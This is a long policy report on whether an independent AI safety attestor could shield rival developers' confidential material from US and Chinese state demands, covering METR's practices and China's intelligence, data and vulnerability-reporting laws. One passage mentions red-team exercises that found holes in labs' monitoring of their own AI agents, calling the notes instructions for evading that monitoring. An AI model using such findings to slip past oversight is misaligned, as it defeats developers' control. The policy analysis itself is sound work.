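# Can an AI Safety Attestor Keep Rival Developers' Secrets from the US and Chinese Governments?

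## What does an attestor hold, and what does it promise?

An AI safety attestor is a body that inspects AI developers' confidential material and tells others only whether the developers are keeping agreed safety commitments. Financial auditors similarly read a company's books and give investors an opinion on them. "Confidential material" means whatever a developer shows the attestor and wants hidden from rivals and governments. It can include training methods, unreleased test results, security details and model weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model.

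A developer that opens its files to an attestor relies on the attestor's promise to keep them confidential. Thieves, careless staff, or an attestor that chooses to help a government can defeat that promise. Compelled disclosure is a separate problem, because the law can force even an honest and careful attestor to hand over the files. The United States and China both have such laws, and an attestor that serves developers from both countries has to plan for both.

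Rival developers might accept the risk because the alternative is to take each other's word. Suppose two companies agree not to train beyond a certain scale until they have finished a set of safety tests. A company that keeps the agreement falls behind if the other cheats. Training logs and internal test results would show whether either had cheated, but neither company will share them with the other. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that every leading developer host a team of outside evaluators with the same access as an employee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) quotes him calling this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Pacing commitments are promises to slow development down.

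The same reasoning applies between countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification would let China and the United States pursue shared commitments with more confidence that the other side is upholding them. But rivals may find no third party that they all trust, which is partly why the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* favours building checks into computer chips.

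### From a verdict to the weights

At a minimum, an attestor holds its own verdict, pass or fail, and even that can reveal information. If the commitment is "train no model above this level", a rival that learns of a fail can infer that such a model probably exists.

How much evidence an attestor needs depends on the commitment it is checking. To check a cap on computing power, it might need only chip counts, energy readings and usage logs, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. Checking a commitment to keep a model "safe" takes far more evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies yet make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. If Cotra is right, the attestor has to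 use its own judgement, so it has to read widely and hold more material.

METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, sorts the company data it handles into four grades of sensitivity (METR, 2026, *Update on Security at METR*). The lowest grade covers published results, and the second covers unpublished work on public models. The third covers the outputs of private models, hidden chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), and access keys to models that are unreleased or lack their usual safeguards. The top grade covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. The documents METR receives can be quite ordinary. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, it received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of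 "Risks from automated R&D" section*).

Evaluators also learn how a company defends itself. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 that tested such defenses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Until the company fixes them, the notes from the exercise amount to instructions for getting past its monitoring.

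METR's ranking omits model weights. A developer can cancel an access key that lets an evaluator query its model, but nobody can recall a copy of the weights. An attestor might still want a copy, for instance to study the model's internals without the developer watching.

A commercial rival would probably gain most from weights and training methods. Weights would give it the finished product without the cost of training, and methods would help it build the next one. Anthropic's behaviour suggests such information is valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Raw chains of thought are also valuable, because a rival can train its own model to imitate them.

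An intelligence agency would rank the same items a little differently. It would value the weights most, because with them it could run the model without safeguards and out of the developer's sight. Security details would rank nearly as high, since they could help the agency steal the weights later or watch the company for years. The agency could also use unreleased results on hacking ability to learn what tools an adversary will soon have. It would care little about release dates, which matter to a competitor for a few months.

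### What evaluators do now

No existing evaluator is an attestor in the strict sense, because evaluators publish findings and reasons as well as verdicts. METR comes closest. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four rivals (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what METR could reveal about it. Any of them could have left the exercise silently before giving that approval.

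The access has since deepened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access and that SecureBio and Accenture were also serving as evaluators. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it has no veto over what METR publishes.

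The company equipment matters legally because it lets an evaluator see documents without holding them. A document that a METR employee opens on an Anthropic laptop may never leave Anthropic's systems. METR would then hold only its notes, its drafts and whatever its staff remember, but a court can order people to testify as well as to produce papers.

Gyges objects that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This is a serious complaint about METR's verdict, but the same dependence gives METR a strong reason to guard Anthropic's secrets, since it needs Anthropic's goodwill. A rival deciding whether to hand over its own files would be less reassured.

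Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators at OpenAI might therefore also see far more information than they hold.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies undertook to partner with an "independent external auditor" that would assess whether their internal controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor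 model safety'*) adds that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). All six companies are American, so these auditors need not hold any Chinese developer's files, but an auditor that works for several of the companies would still hold rivals' secrets at the same time.

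Public bodies have begun to take an interest in the redacted material. On 27 November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee in Britain wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. The exchange involved no legal order. But METR's staff have also seen the redacted evidence, and an authority with the power to compel disclosure could go to them.

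### Leaks, insiders and legal demands

METR described its safeguards for such material in *How We Protect Confidential Information*, a February 2026 statement. It sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also runs background checks, logs slips and near-misses, and restricts which devices can access its systems.

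These measures address real dangers. METR disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits. In May, while other attackers were probing its systems, a bug made some sensitive model output accessible in principle. METR believes nobody took it.

The February statement covers leaks, insiders and breaches, but not how METR would respond to a subpoena, a search warrant or a secret order. METR may well have a plan that it has not published, but the published measures would do little against a legal order. Codenames hide a developer's identity from someone who overhears a conversation, but a court can order staff to explain them. Silos limit how many employees know a secret, but the organisation still has the file.

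METR also works with governments by choice. It belongs to a consortium of the US standards agency NIST, partners with the AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. A developer can ask about such cooperation before signing anything.

A confidentiality agreement usually handles legal demands with a single exception, which lets the recipient disclose what a law or court order requires. In exchange, the recipient typically agrees to warn the owner first where the law allows, to help the owner seek a protective order (a court's limit on who may see the material), and to hand over no more than required. Agreements include this exception because courts generally won't let a private contract excuse someone from obeying a valid order.

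The warning is the valuable part for the developer, because the owner of a secret will usually fight harder for it than the body keeping it. But the attestor promises a warning only "where the law allows", so the developer gets none when the demand comes with a gag order, a legal ban on telling anyone, including the owner, about the demand. Many of these clauses also refer to "applicable law" without naming a country. Under such a clause, an attestor in Beijing could give an American developer's files to a Chinese agency, or an attestor in California could give a Chinese developer's files to an American one, without breaching its contract.

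### Three different promises

"Your secrets are safe with us" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally believable.

Developers would most like an attestor to promise that it will never disclose their secrets. An attestor can keep that promise only if no state has power over it, or if its staff will accept fines or prison rather than comply with an order to disclose. The promise also contradicts the usual contract clause, which allows disclosure when the law requires it.

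A law-abiding attestor can honestly promise to disclose secrets only under a valid order, and to contest that order. The value of this promise depends on whether there is an independent court to hear the challenge, and whether anyone ever wins there. The promise also allows disclosure under an order that is valid in American law, which can be exactly what the Chinese developer feared.

"We hold nothing worth demanding" is a claim about what the attestor's files contain, not about its willingness to resist a demand. Encryption, early deletion or inspection on the developer's premises might make that claim true. But an attestor that kept no evidence will struggle to defend a verdict that somebody disputes a year later.

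The promises also differ in how far a developer can check them. A developer can't distinguish an attestor that has obeyed a demand under a gag order from one that has never received a demand. But a developer can at least try to inspect in advance what an attestor stores.

### How a state reaches a body

A state can enforce its demands against a body through territory, persons or control of data. A body has legal exposure if it is subject to a law that could compel disclosure, even if no authority has ever used that law against it.

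A state can reach an attestor most simply within its own territory, where officials can search the attestor's offices, seize its servers or freeze its bank accounts. The state also has authority over companies formed under its law and people who live there, and it often claims authority over its citizens abroad. A US court, for example, can in some circumstances subpoena an American who lives in another country. Employees are easier to pressure if they have family or property in their home country.

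A person can control data that is stored outside the country. The US test is whether the person has "possession, custody or control" of it. Possession means having the material, and custody means keeping it, perhaps for someone else. Control extends to material the person can obtain, wherever it is. American courts disagree about whether the person must have a legal right to get the documents or only the practical ability to get them. Under the looser reading, an evaluator arguably controls files it can open from a borrowed laptop.

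The new danger an attestor creates is mostly that each developer's files come within reach of the *other* country's government, since each government can already make demands of its own developers. This is easiest to see with four hypothetical attestors. Each holds one file from a US developer and one from a Chinese developer. Both files contain unreleased test results, training logs and security findings, but no model weights.

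- **A US nonprofit.** METR is the natural model. According to METR's *Privacy Notice* (2026), it is a Delaware corporation that uses Google for email and document storage and Slack for internal discussion. US authorities can use all three routes. China's main route is through persons, such as Chinese citizens on the staff or inspectors who travel to China to see the developer there.
- **A Beijing institute.** Its office, staff and servers are in China, so the positions reverse. The United States has a route only if the institute employs Americans, opens an office in the United States or leaves a copy of its files with an American company.
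- **A Swiss foundation that rents US cloud storage.** Its board and staff work in Geneva under Swiss law. An American company stores the files, perhaps on machines in Zurich, which gives US authorities a route through control of data even if the foundation has never employed an American. China has no comparable route unless the foundation has Chinese staff or keeps something in China.
- **A treaty body.** The United States and China create it by agreement and staff it jointly, and it runs its own servers. Its building still stands in some host country and its inspectors are still somebody's citizens, so its protection has to come from whatever immunity the treaty grants.

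## What can Chinese security agencies require under the National Intelligence Law?

Of the four hypothetical attestors, the Beijing institute would be the easiest for Chinese agencies to reach, because it keeps its US developer's file in China. Foreign warnings about Chinese organisations usually cite the National Intelligence Law, which took effect on 28 June 2017, the day after China's legislature passed it.

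The law gives powers to the state security organs, the intelligence arms of the police, and military intelligence. It doesn't name individual agencies, but the main civilian one is the Ministry of State Security. The legislature amended the law in April 2018. *中華人民共和国国家情報法* (2026), a translation by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, lists no later amendment as of its 12 March 2026 update. The 2017 text already included the duty to assist.

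### What the articles allow

Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. The law does not define "organisation". A May 2017 draft named enterprises and social groups, but the final version does not. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, takes the cut as a sign that the drafters had to soften the duty. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, infers instead that the drafters wanted a word general enough to cover every type of body. The institute is an organisation under either interpretation.

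Article 14 lets intelligence agencies apply this general duty to particular cases by requiring "relevant" organisations and citizens to give "necessary" support, assistance and cooperation. The Chinese verb, *yaoqiu*, can mean either ask or demand. Tanner translates it as "demand", while the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The article does not require a written order, a judge's approval or a stated reason. Tanner reports one corporate security specialist's fear that officers could walk into a firm's Beijing office, show their badges and demand technical help.

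Article 16 is probably more important for an attestor than Article 14, although critics quote it less. Officers who have approval and show identification may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take relevant files, materials and objects. They can do this themselves, whereas Article 14 relies on the institute to help them. Article 16 does not mention a court or exempt files that belong to a foreign company.

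Article 17 lets officers use or requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and set up their own equipment on the premises if necessary. They must return the property afterwards and pay for its use. Article 10 lets the agencies work "at home and abroad", which matters much more to an attestor that has moved out of China than to the Beijing institute.

The law also encourages cooperation by committing the state to protect people and organisations that help, reward major contributions, and compensate property losses that result from helping. An institute that lost its American clients after cooperating could perhaps claim compensation, but that would not restore its client base.

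Several articles limit the agencies. Article 8 requires them to act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Article 19 forbids officers to exceed their powers or leak trade secrets, and Article 31 provides for punishing those who do. Article 27 lets anyone report an agency that breaks the rules. The authority that receives the complaint must investigate promptly and report back, and nobody may retaliate.

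These protections mostly apply after an agency has acted. Tanner notes that the law has no procedure for suspending an improper demand, and that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves. The trade-secret rule in Article 19 prohibits officers from leaking trade secrets but doesn't prevent them from collecting them. In principle, it might stop officers from passing an American developer's training methods to a Chinese rival. But Article 2 includes economic development among the interests that intelligence work serves, and the Government of Canada expected Chinese agencies to continue their economic espionage.

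Article 28 lets an agency recommend that an employer dismiss or discipline someone who obstructs intelligence work. State security or police officers can also issue a warning or detain the person for up to 15 days, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct amounts to a crime. Tanner points out that the law does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help.

Article 29 sets the same detention for leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work. Together with the secrecy duty in Article 7, it amounts to a standing gag order, so officers would not need a new one for each demand. The officers' visit would very probably be a state secret itself, in which case the institute could not lawfully warn the developer.

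### Similar duties in other laws

Article 77 of the National Security Law of 2015 also obliges citizens and organisations to give security agencies the support and assistance they need, so the institute would gain little by persuading officers that the National Intelligence Law did not apply. ODNI's *Safeguarding Our Future*, a 2023 bulletin from US counterintelligence officials, warns that the National Security Law may compel Chinese employees of American companies to help with investigations.

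Article 32 of the revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, requires people and organisations to provide information truthfully when state security officers investigate espionage, and forbids them to refuse. The National Intelligence Law does not expressly forbid refusal. Article 32 applies only to espionage inquiries, but the 2023 revision also widened the definition of espionage. According to ODNI, the definition used to cover state secrets and intelligence, and now extends to any documents, data, materials or items related to national security interests. The law does not define those terms.

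An attestor's ordinary work could set off such an inquiry. The Beijing institute inspects a Chinese developer's models and issues a verdict that Americans will read. If officers suspected that some of the Chinese developer's security findings had gone out with the verdict, they could open an espionage case and ask for the American developer's file as evidence of what the institute and the Americans had exchanged. Carlsson writes that China's secrecy and counter-espionage rules can already deter companies from thorough due diligence, since investigators often can't predict what sensitive information they will find. Raids on consultancies in China have made companies more fearful.

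### How much does "in accordance with the law" limit?

Tanner reads the National Intelligence Law as a shift from defence to offence. The original Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 required organisations to prevent and stop spying against China, while the newer law requires them to help China's agencies gather intelligence.

Much of Tanner's case rests on the law's omissions. The law never defines "intelligence" or "intelligence work", whereas the main American intelligence order, Executive Order 12333, contains detailed definitions, procedures and prohibitions. Article 2 ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "overall" concept of national security, which covers economic, social and technological matters as well as military ones. No article authorises anyone to refuse a question or withhold a document. Chinese criminal procedure gives people no right to silence, but Tanner is unsure whether the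 same rule applies to intelligence inquiries. Implementing regulations could settle some of these questions, but officials may keep them secret.

Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, replied to such fears in the *Financial Times*. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* quotes him as accepting that citizens must support intelligence work, but insisting that the work "must be defensive in nature". Article 11 of the law gives this reading some support, because all the information it requires agencies to collect concerns foreign-linked conduct that endangers China's security or interests.

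Jeremy Daum, writing for the website China Law Translate in 2024, also treats Article 11 as the best clue to what "intelligence work" means. He doubts that Article 7 was ever meant to make people gather or share information. Article 7 has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and Article 28 punishes only obstruction. Daum adds that the phrase "in accordance with the law" could make other statutes apply, such as the one protecting personal information.

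Both arguments are weak. Article 11 assigns the agencies a task without limiting them to it, and Article 2 also has them supply information for major national decisions. The phrase "in accordance with the law" protects a file only if another law forbids officers to take it. A personal-information statute might protect the names in a training log, but an American developer would worry about the rest of the log.

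The most detailed narrow reading came from a company with a great deal at stake. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator in May 2018. Yang (2019), in *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, sets out its main claims:

1. No Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors, which are hidden routes into a network.
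2. Intelligence officers cannot make a company act against its legitimate interests.
3. Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China fall outside the law's territorial reach.
4. The authorities may demand help only for "clear and specific" counter-espionage goals.

Huawei also had Clifford Chance, a London law firm, review the opinion. The firm called the analysis sound but stated that it was not authorised to advise on Chinese law. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that one of the opinion's authors belonged to the Communist Party, and that Chinese lawyers who openly challenge the Party risk disbarment and prison. The opinion may still be right, but its authors could hardly have published the opposite conclusion, so their conclusion is weak evidence.

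Other lawyers disagreed. Lester Ross, of the American firm WilmerHale, told Yang that the backdoor argument was "disingenuous" because it left out the larger question of how Huawei must cooperate with Chinese intelligence. Wang Congwei, of the Beijing firm Jingshi, said that Huawei "cannot refuse".

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, makes the more basic objection that Zhong Lun's argument assumes somebody will enforce the text against the state. Clarke told Reynolds, for *US Legal Expert*, that Chinese courts "do not operate as a check on the state" because they are an arm of it. Officials also would not need a court to punish a company that refused. *Huawei* (2019), a blog post on the dispute, quotes Clarke on the "whole variety of pressures" open to the government besides prosecution.

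Huawei responded with another commissioned paper, which called Clarke's interpretation misguided. According to Reynolds, the paper argued that Huawei could sue under the Administrative Procedure Law if the government forced it to install spyware. It also cited a court directory listing millions of cases in which firms had sought relief from administrative acts. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania, another American specialist, also largely supported Huawei's position.

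Those millions of cases are good evidence that Chinese firms sue officials, but not that any firm has sued an intelligence agency over a demand for help. A partner at a Chinese law firm told Yang that China "does not have such a litigation path". Zhong Lun's own spokesperson said it was normal to have no published precedent because such cases were rare.

Daum's view is close to Clarke's on whether people can refuse in practice. Daum's "What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter" accepts that people would still struggle to resist a direct request from the security services. Carlsson likewise attributes the difficulty of refusing to basic power relations and custom, and thinks the law confirmed an existing practice. So the dispute over Article 7 is largely about what the statute added, and much less about whether a company in China could refuse.

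The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred the use of certain federal subsidies for Huawei equipment while the law's interpretation was still unsettled. In *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2020), the FCC reasoned that the law posed a risk even if a more benign reading was possible, because Huawei's reading could not bind the Chinese government. SIIS (2021), a foreign-policy institute in Shanghai, rejects this style of interpretation and accuses a US government advisory of "malicious extensions" of the law. But a developer choosing an attestor has the same problem as the FCC, because a narrow reading protects the developer's file only if the officers who demand it accept that reading or someone can make them accept it.

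### A request for the American file

Suppose two officers of the Ministry of State Security come to the Beijing institute and ask for the American developer's file.

If Tanner's reading of the National Intelligence Law is right, the institute must give security officers the developer's file when they ask for it. Officers can make this request under Article 14, and Article 16 lets them take the file if the staff hesitate. Staff who stall risk being accused of obstruction, and anyone who warns the developer risks detention.

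If Gu is right, the officers need a defensive purpose. They could easily find one for demanding the test results if these showed that an unreleased American model was good at hacking. The security findings might qualify too, since they bear on whether somebody could steal that model and use it against China. Demanding the training logs would be harder to justify, because their main use would be to help a Chinese developer catch up. An institute that followed Gu's reading might hand over the test results and try to keep the logs. But the law doesn't let the institute decide which records the officers can demand, or require a judge to decide beforehand. Article 11 also covers threats to China's "interests", a word the officers could interpret broadly.

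Under Daum's reading, the institute's staff might not have to explain the logs or collect more information from the American developer under cover of a routine inspection. An intelligence agency would probably value that continuing access to the developer more than the material the institute already holds. But Daum's reading does little to protect material already in the building, because agencies don't need the staff's help to use Article 16.

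Zhong Lun's arguments help the institute least because they mainly concern backdoors and operations abroad, while the institute needs to protect a file in a Beijing office. Lawyers told Yang that Huawei would find it especially hard to refuse a request for data stored in China. Official assurances also don't cover data held in China, where the institute must obey Chinese law. In 2019 the vice-minister of foreign affairs, Zhang Yesui, said that China asks its companies to obey local laws while abroad, and Premier Li Keqiang said that the government would not ask them to spy on other countries.

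Clarke would probably consider this legal analysis irrelevant. Officials can threaten the directors' careers and the official permission the institute needs to operate without citing any article of the law. The FCC lists control of subsidies and outright threats among the extra-legal pressures available to the Chinese government.

The American developer should therefore expect Chinese security agencies to get the file under any of these readings. The institute could cite Gu's reading to withhold the training logs, or Daum's to refuse to become an active spy, but it would have to make either argument to the officers themselves.

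### Why has no case come to light?

No Chinese agency is publicly known to have used Article 7 or Article 14 to make a named company hand over files. Lawyers told Yang in 2019 that the law was untested in this area. The FCC cited no such case in its 2020 analysis of the law, although it also had classified information that it did not publish. Carlsson's 2025 brief does not describe one either. Huawei maintained that no government had ever asked it to do intelligence work, a claim that *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) set out to answer.

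The evidence is better for demands that did not rely on this law. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo provided information about his emails. Huawei received security demands from the Chinese government as early as the 1990s, according to an interview with Eva Dou, who wrote a book about the company. A reader quotes the interview in a comment on *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance* (Schneier, 2025). The Government of Canada lists compelled cooperation by Chinese citizens among the practices that observers had seen long before the law officially approved them.

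Agencies could have used Articles 7 and 14 many times without any public record of it. A company that receives a demand has to keep it secret, and a company that complies has no dispute to take to court. Officers can also ask for help without citing an article, or rely on the Counter-Espionage Law. The public record of American demands is fuller partly because companies there have sued over secret demands for information, as Tanner notes, and the lawsuits became public.

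Still, if agencies had routinely cited Article 14 to companies for nine years, some former employee now living abroad would probably have described it, so the absence of such accounts is some evidence that agencies don't often invoke the law by name. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen to the Beijing institute, because few ordinary companies in China hold anything that an intelligence agency would want as much as a leading American AI developer's security findings.

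## What do China's data rules compel, and what do they forbid?

China's data laws give the police and the Ministry of State Security a second legal basis for demanding the Beijing institute's files, in addition to the general duty to assist intelligence work. The laws also forbid the institute from giving files to foreign courts without permission, and they restrict what a Chinese developer may send abroad.

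### What the institute must hand over

Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies when police or state security organs need data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Organisations and individuals "shall cooperate", according to *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, which includes an inspector's paper notes.

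Officers must first go through "strict approval procedures", but the law leaves the details to other state rules. It doesn't specify who approves a request or give the organisation a right to see the approval. Cory (2026) argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China has no independent courts and no transparency rule that would reveal such access.

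An organisation that refuses to cooperate faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,400 to $74,000), and the staff responsible face 10,000 to 100,000 yuan each. A well-funded institute could pay that, but its staff would probably worry more about the National Intelligence Law, which lets officers detain people who obstruct them.

Article 30 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires "network operators" to give police and national security agencies technical support and assistance. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, the term covers anyone who owns or manages a network, and even a few linked computers count as one. The institute would almost certainly qualify. The duty matters most if the institute has encrypted its files, because officers who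 had taken a disk could ask the staff to unlock it. Article 30 doesn't mention decryption, but its wording is broad enough to cover it. The law sets no specific fine for refusing this support.

### What may not leave China

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is a blocking rule. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored on the mainland to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies unless the competent Chinese authorities approve. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law sets the same condition for personal information.

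The fine for breaking Article 36 is 100,000 to 1,000,000 yuan. If the consequences are serious, it rises to 1,000,000 to 5,000,000 yuan, and regulators can suspend the business or revoke its licence. The institute's maximum fine for obeying a foreign court is therefore ten times its maximum fine for refusing a Chinese agency.

Article 36 covers only foreign justice and law enforcement bodies, so it doesn't stop the institute from sending a verdict to an American developer. But several other rules restrict the evidence behind the verdict.

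**Important data.** The Data Security Law requires officials to grade data by the harm that leaking or misusing it would cause, and to list the "important" kinds in catalogues. Cory describes a March 2024 national standard as the technical backbone of this system. A Chinese model's results on hacking tests could plausibly count as important data, since harm to national security is part of the grading. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as telecoms and energy networks, must keep important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Other companies must follow export rules set by the internet regulator and other departments. Fines for illegal exports start at 100,000 yuan, and the company can lose its licence.

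Anyone who handles important data must also send the authorities regular risk reports stating what types they hold and how much, so an institute with such data would have to disclose this before any officer asked.

China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, can cover scientific and technological matters. It also protects "work secrets", official matters that are not state secrets but would still cause harm if disclosed. A Chinese developer that works for the government or the military might hold both kinds of secret, and could not show them to a foreign inspector without official permission.

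**Export controls.** On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of controlled exports. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and could restrict models with 2 trillion parameters or more. *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that models could also be restricted if their training used 10²⁶ operations or if they rank in the global top ten in certain assessments.

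The draft exempts technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If it becomes law in this form, a Chinese developer could let a foreign attestor query a model over the internet, but would probably need a licence to send the attestor the model's weights or training methods. China may later restrict remote access to unreleased models too. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

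A separate registration duty has applied since 16 October to transfers of ownership abroad, licences for overseas use, and deals that give a foreign entity effective control of the technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had completed registration by 22 October, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). An inspector who only reads documents acquires no ownership, licence or control, so an inspection probably wouldn't trigger the duty.

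Chinese regulators enforce the rules on sending data abroad, at least for personal information. In September 2025 the police penalised Dior's Shanghai company for sending customers' details to its headquarters in France. JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025) lists the three approval routes that the company had skipped: a security assessment, a standard contract, and certification. In January 2026 Shanghai's internet regulator published two more penalties for illegal transfers, one against a hotel management company (summarised by the Chinese law firm JunHe, 2026). By August, PL&B's *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (2026) listed such transfers among regulators' three clear priorities. Dior had sent the data to its own parent company, so an institute shouldn't expect leniency just because it trusts the recipient.

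### Where reports of security flaws go

China has separate rules for security flaws. In July 2021 three Chinese agencies issued provisions on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software. A company that learns of a flaw in its product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Two days is often too short to fix the flaw, so the ministry can learn of it while attackers could still use it.

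*Sleight of hand*, a study for the American think tank the Atlantic Council, traces what happens to the reports (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). The provisions require the ministry to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, China's computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs an older database and distributes its contents to partner organisations. These partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, a military contractor that the study links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

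The provisions do not mention the Ministry of State Security, which explains the study's title. In an interview with The World (2024), one of its authors compared the arrangement to a hypothetical US law under which companies would have to report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the CIA and NSA would work with that agency on the database.

The evidence for this route is good because it comes from the provisions, the older database's charter and lists of its partners. The study's evidence about what happened to the flaws afterwards is more circumstantial. CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022, the first full year under the new rules. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if the ministry had been warning manufacturers, the flaws would have appeared in the database once patches came out. They also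 know of a foreign company that reported its own flaws to the ministry and received no reports in return, while warnings from China about its products fell sharply. The study accepts that there was probably some bureaucratic confusion, which could explain part of this.

None of it shows that hackers used a flaw reported under the 2021 rules. For that, the study relies partly on earlier behaviour. The Ministry of State Security runs another database, to which member companies contribute. In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the ministry was delaying publication of serious flaws there while its hackers used them. Membership requirements imply that 151 companies now supply this database with at least 1,955 flaws a year. Microsoft also reported a rise in Chinese hackers' use of previously unknown flaws in 2022, and thought the new rules were a likely cause. *China's Cyber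 Capabilities* (2022), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

The rules also have defensive uses. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes them as partly an effort to fix flaws quickly, and Cary and Del Rosso accept that shared reports could help security companies detect attacks. Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids departments from using information from their cybersecurity work for any other purpose. But officials who break this rule face internal discipline, and a foreign developer would have no way to find out about the breach.

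### Would the rules cover an attestor?

Suppose the Beijing institute finds a security flaw in the American developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Whether the institute must report the flaw depends on its role. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, distinguish companies that provide products, network operators, and organisations that discover or collect flaws. On their reading, only the product's provider has the two-day duty to report. The institute discovers flaws in other people's systems, so the provisions would only encourage it to tell the ministry.

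The rules do limit whom else the institute can tell. An organisation that discovers a flaw may not give undisclosed details of it to anyone overseas except the product's provider. The institute could therefore warn the American developer, but not an American colleague at another attestor.

I would not expect the American developer to find this very reassuring, a lawyer might say, and there are two grounds for caution.

 

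*Cybersecurity 2026*, a practitioner guide by Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), says the two-day duty also applies to network operators. The institute is a network operator, but the guide's reading probably covers flaws in an operator's own network, not in a system it inspects. The guide doesn't settle the point. Officials may also expect more than the text of the rules requires. Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after it failed to report a flaw in Log4j, widely used software that Alibaba didn't make. Cary and Del Rosso infer that researchers who find flaws in other companies' code have to report them too.

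However, a monitoring system that the American developer uses only internally may not be a "network product", so the text alone probably doesn't oblige the institute to report the hole. State security officers who heard about it could still demand the details under Article 35 of the Data Security Law.

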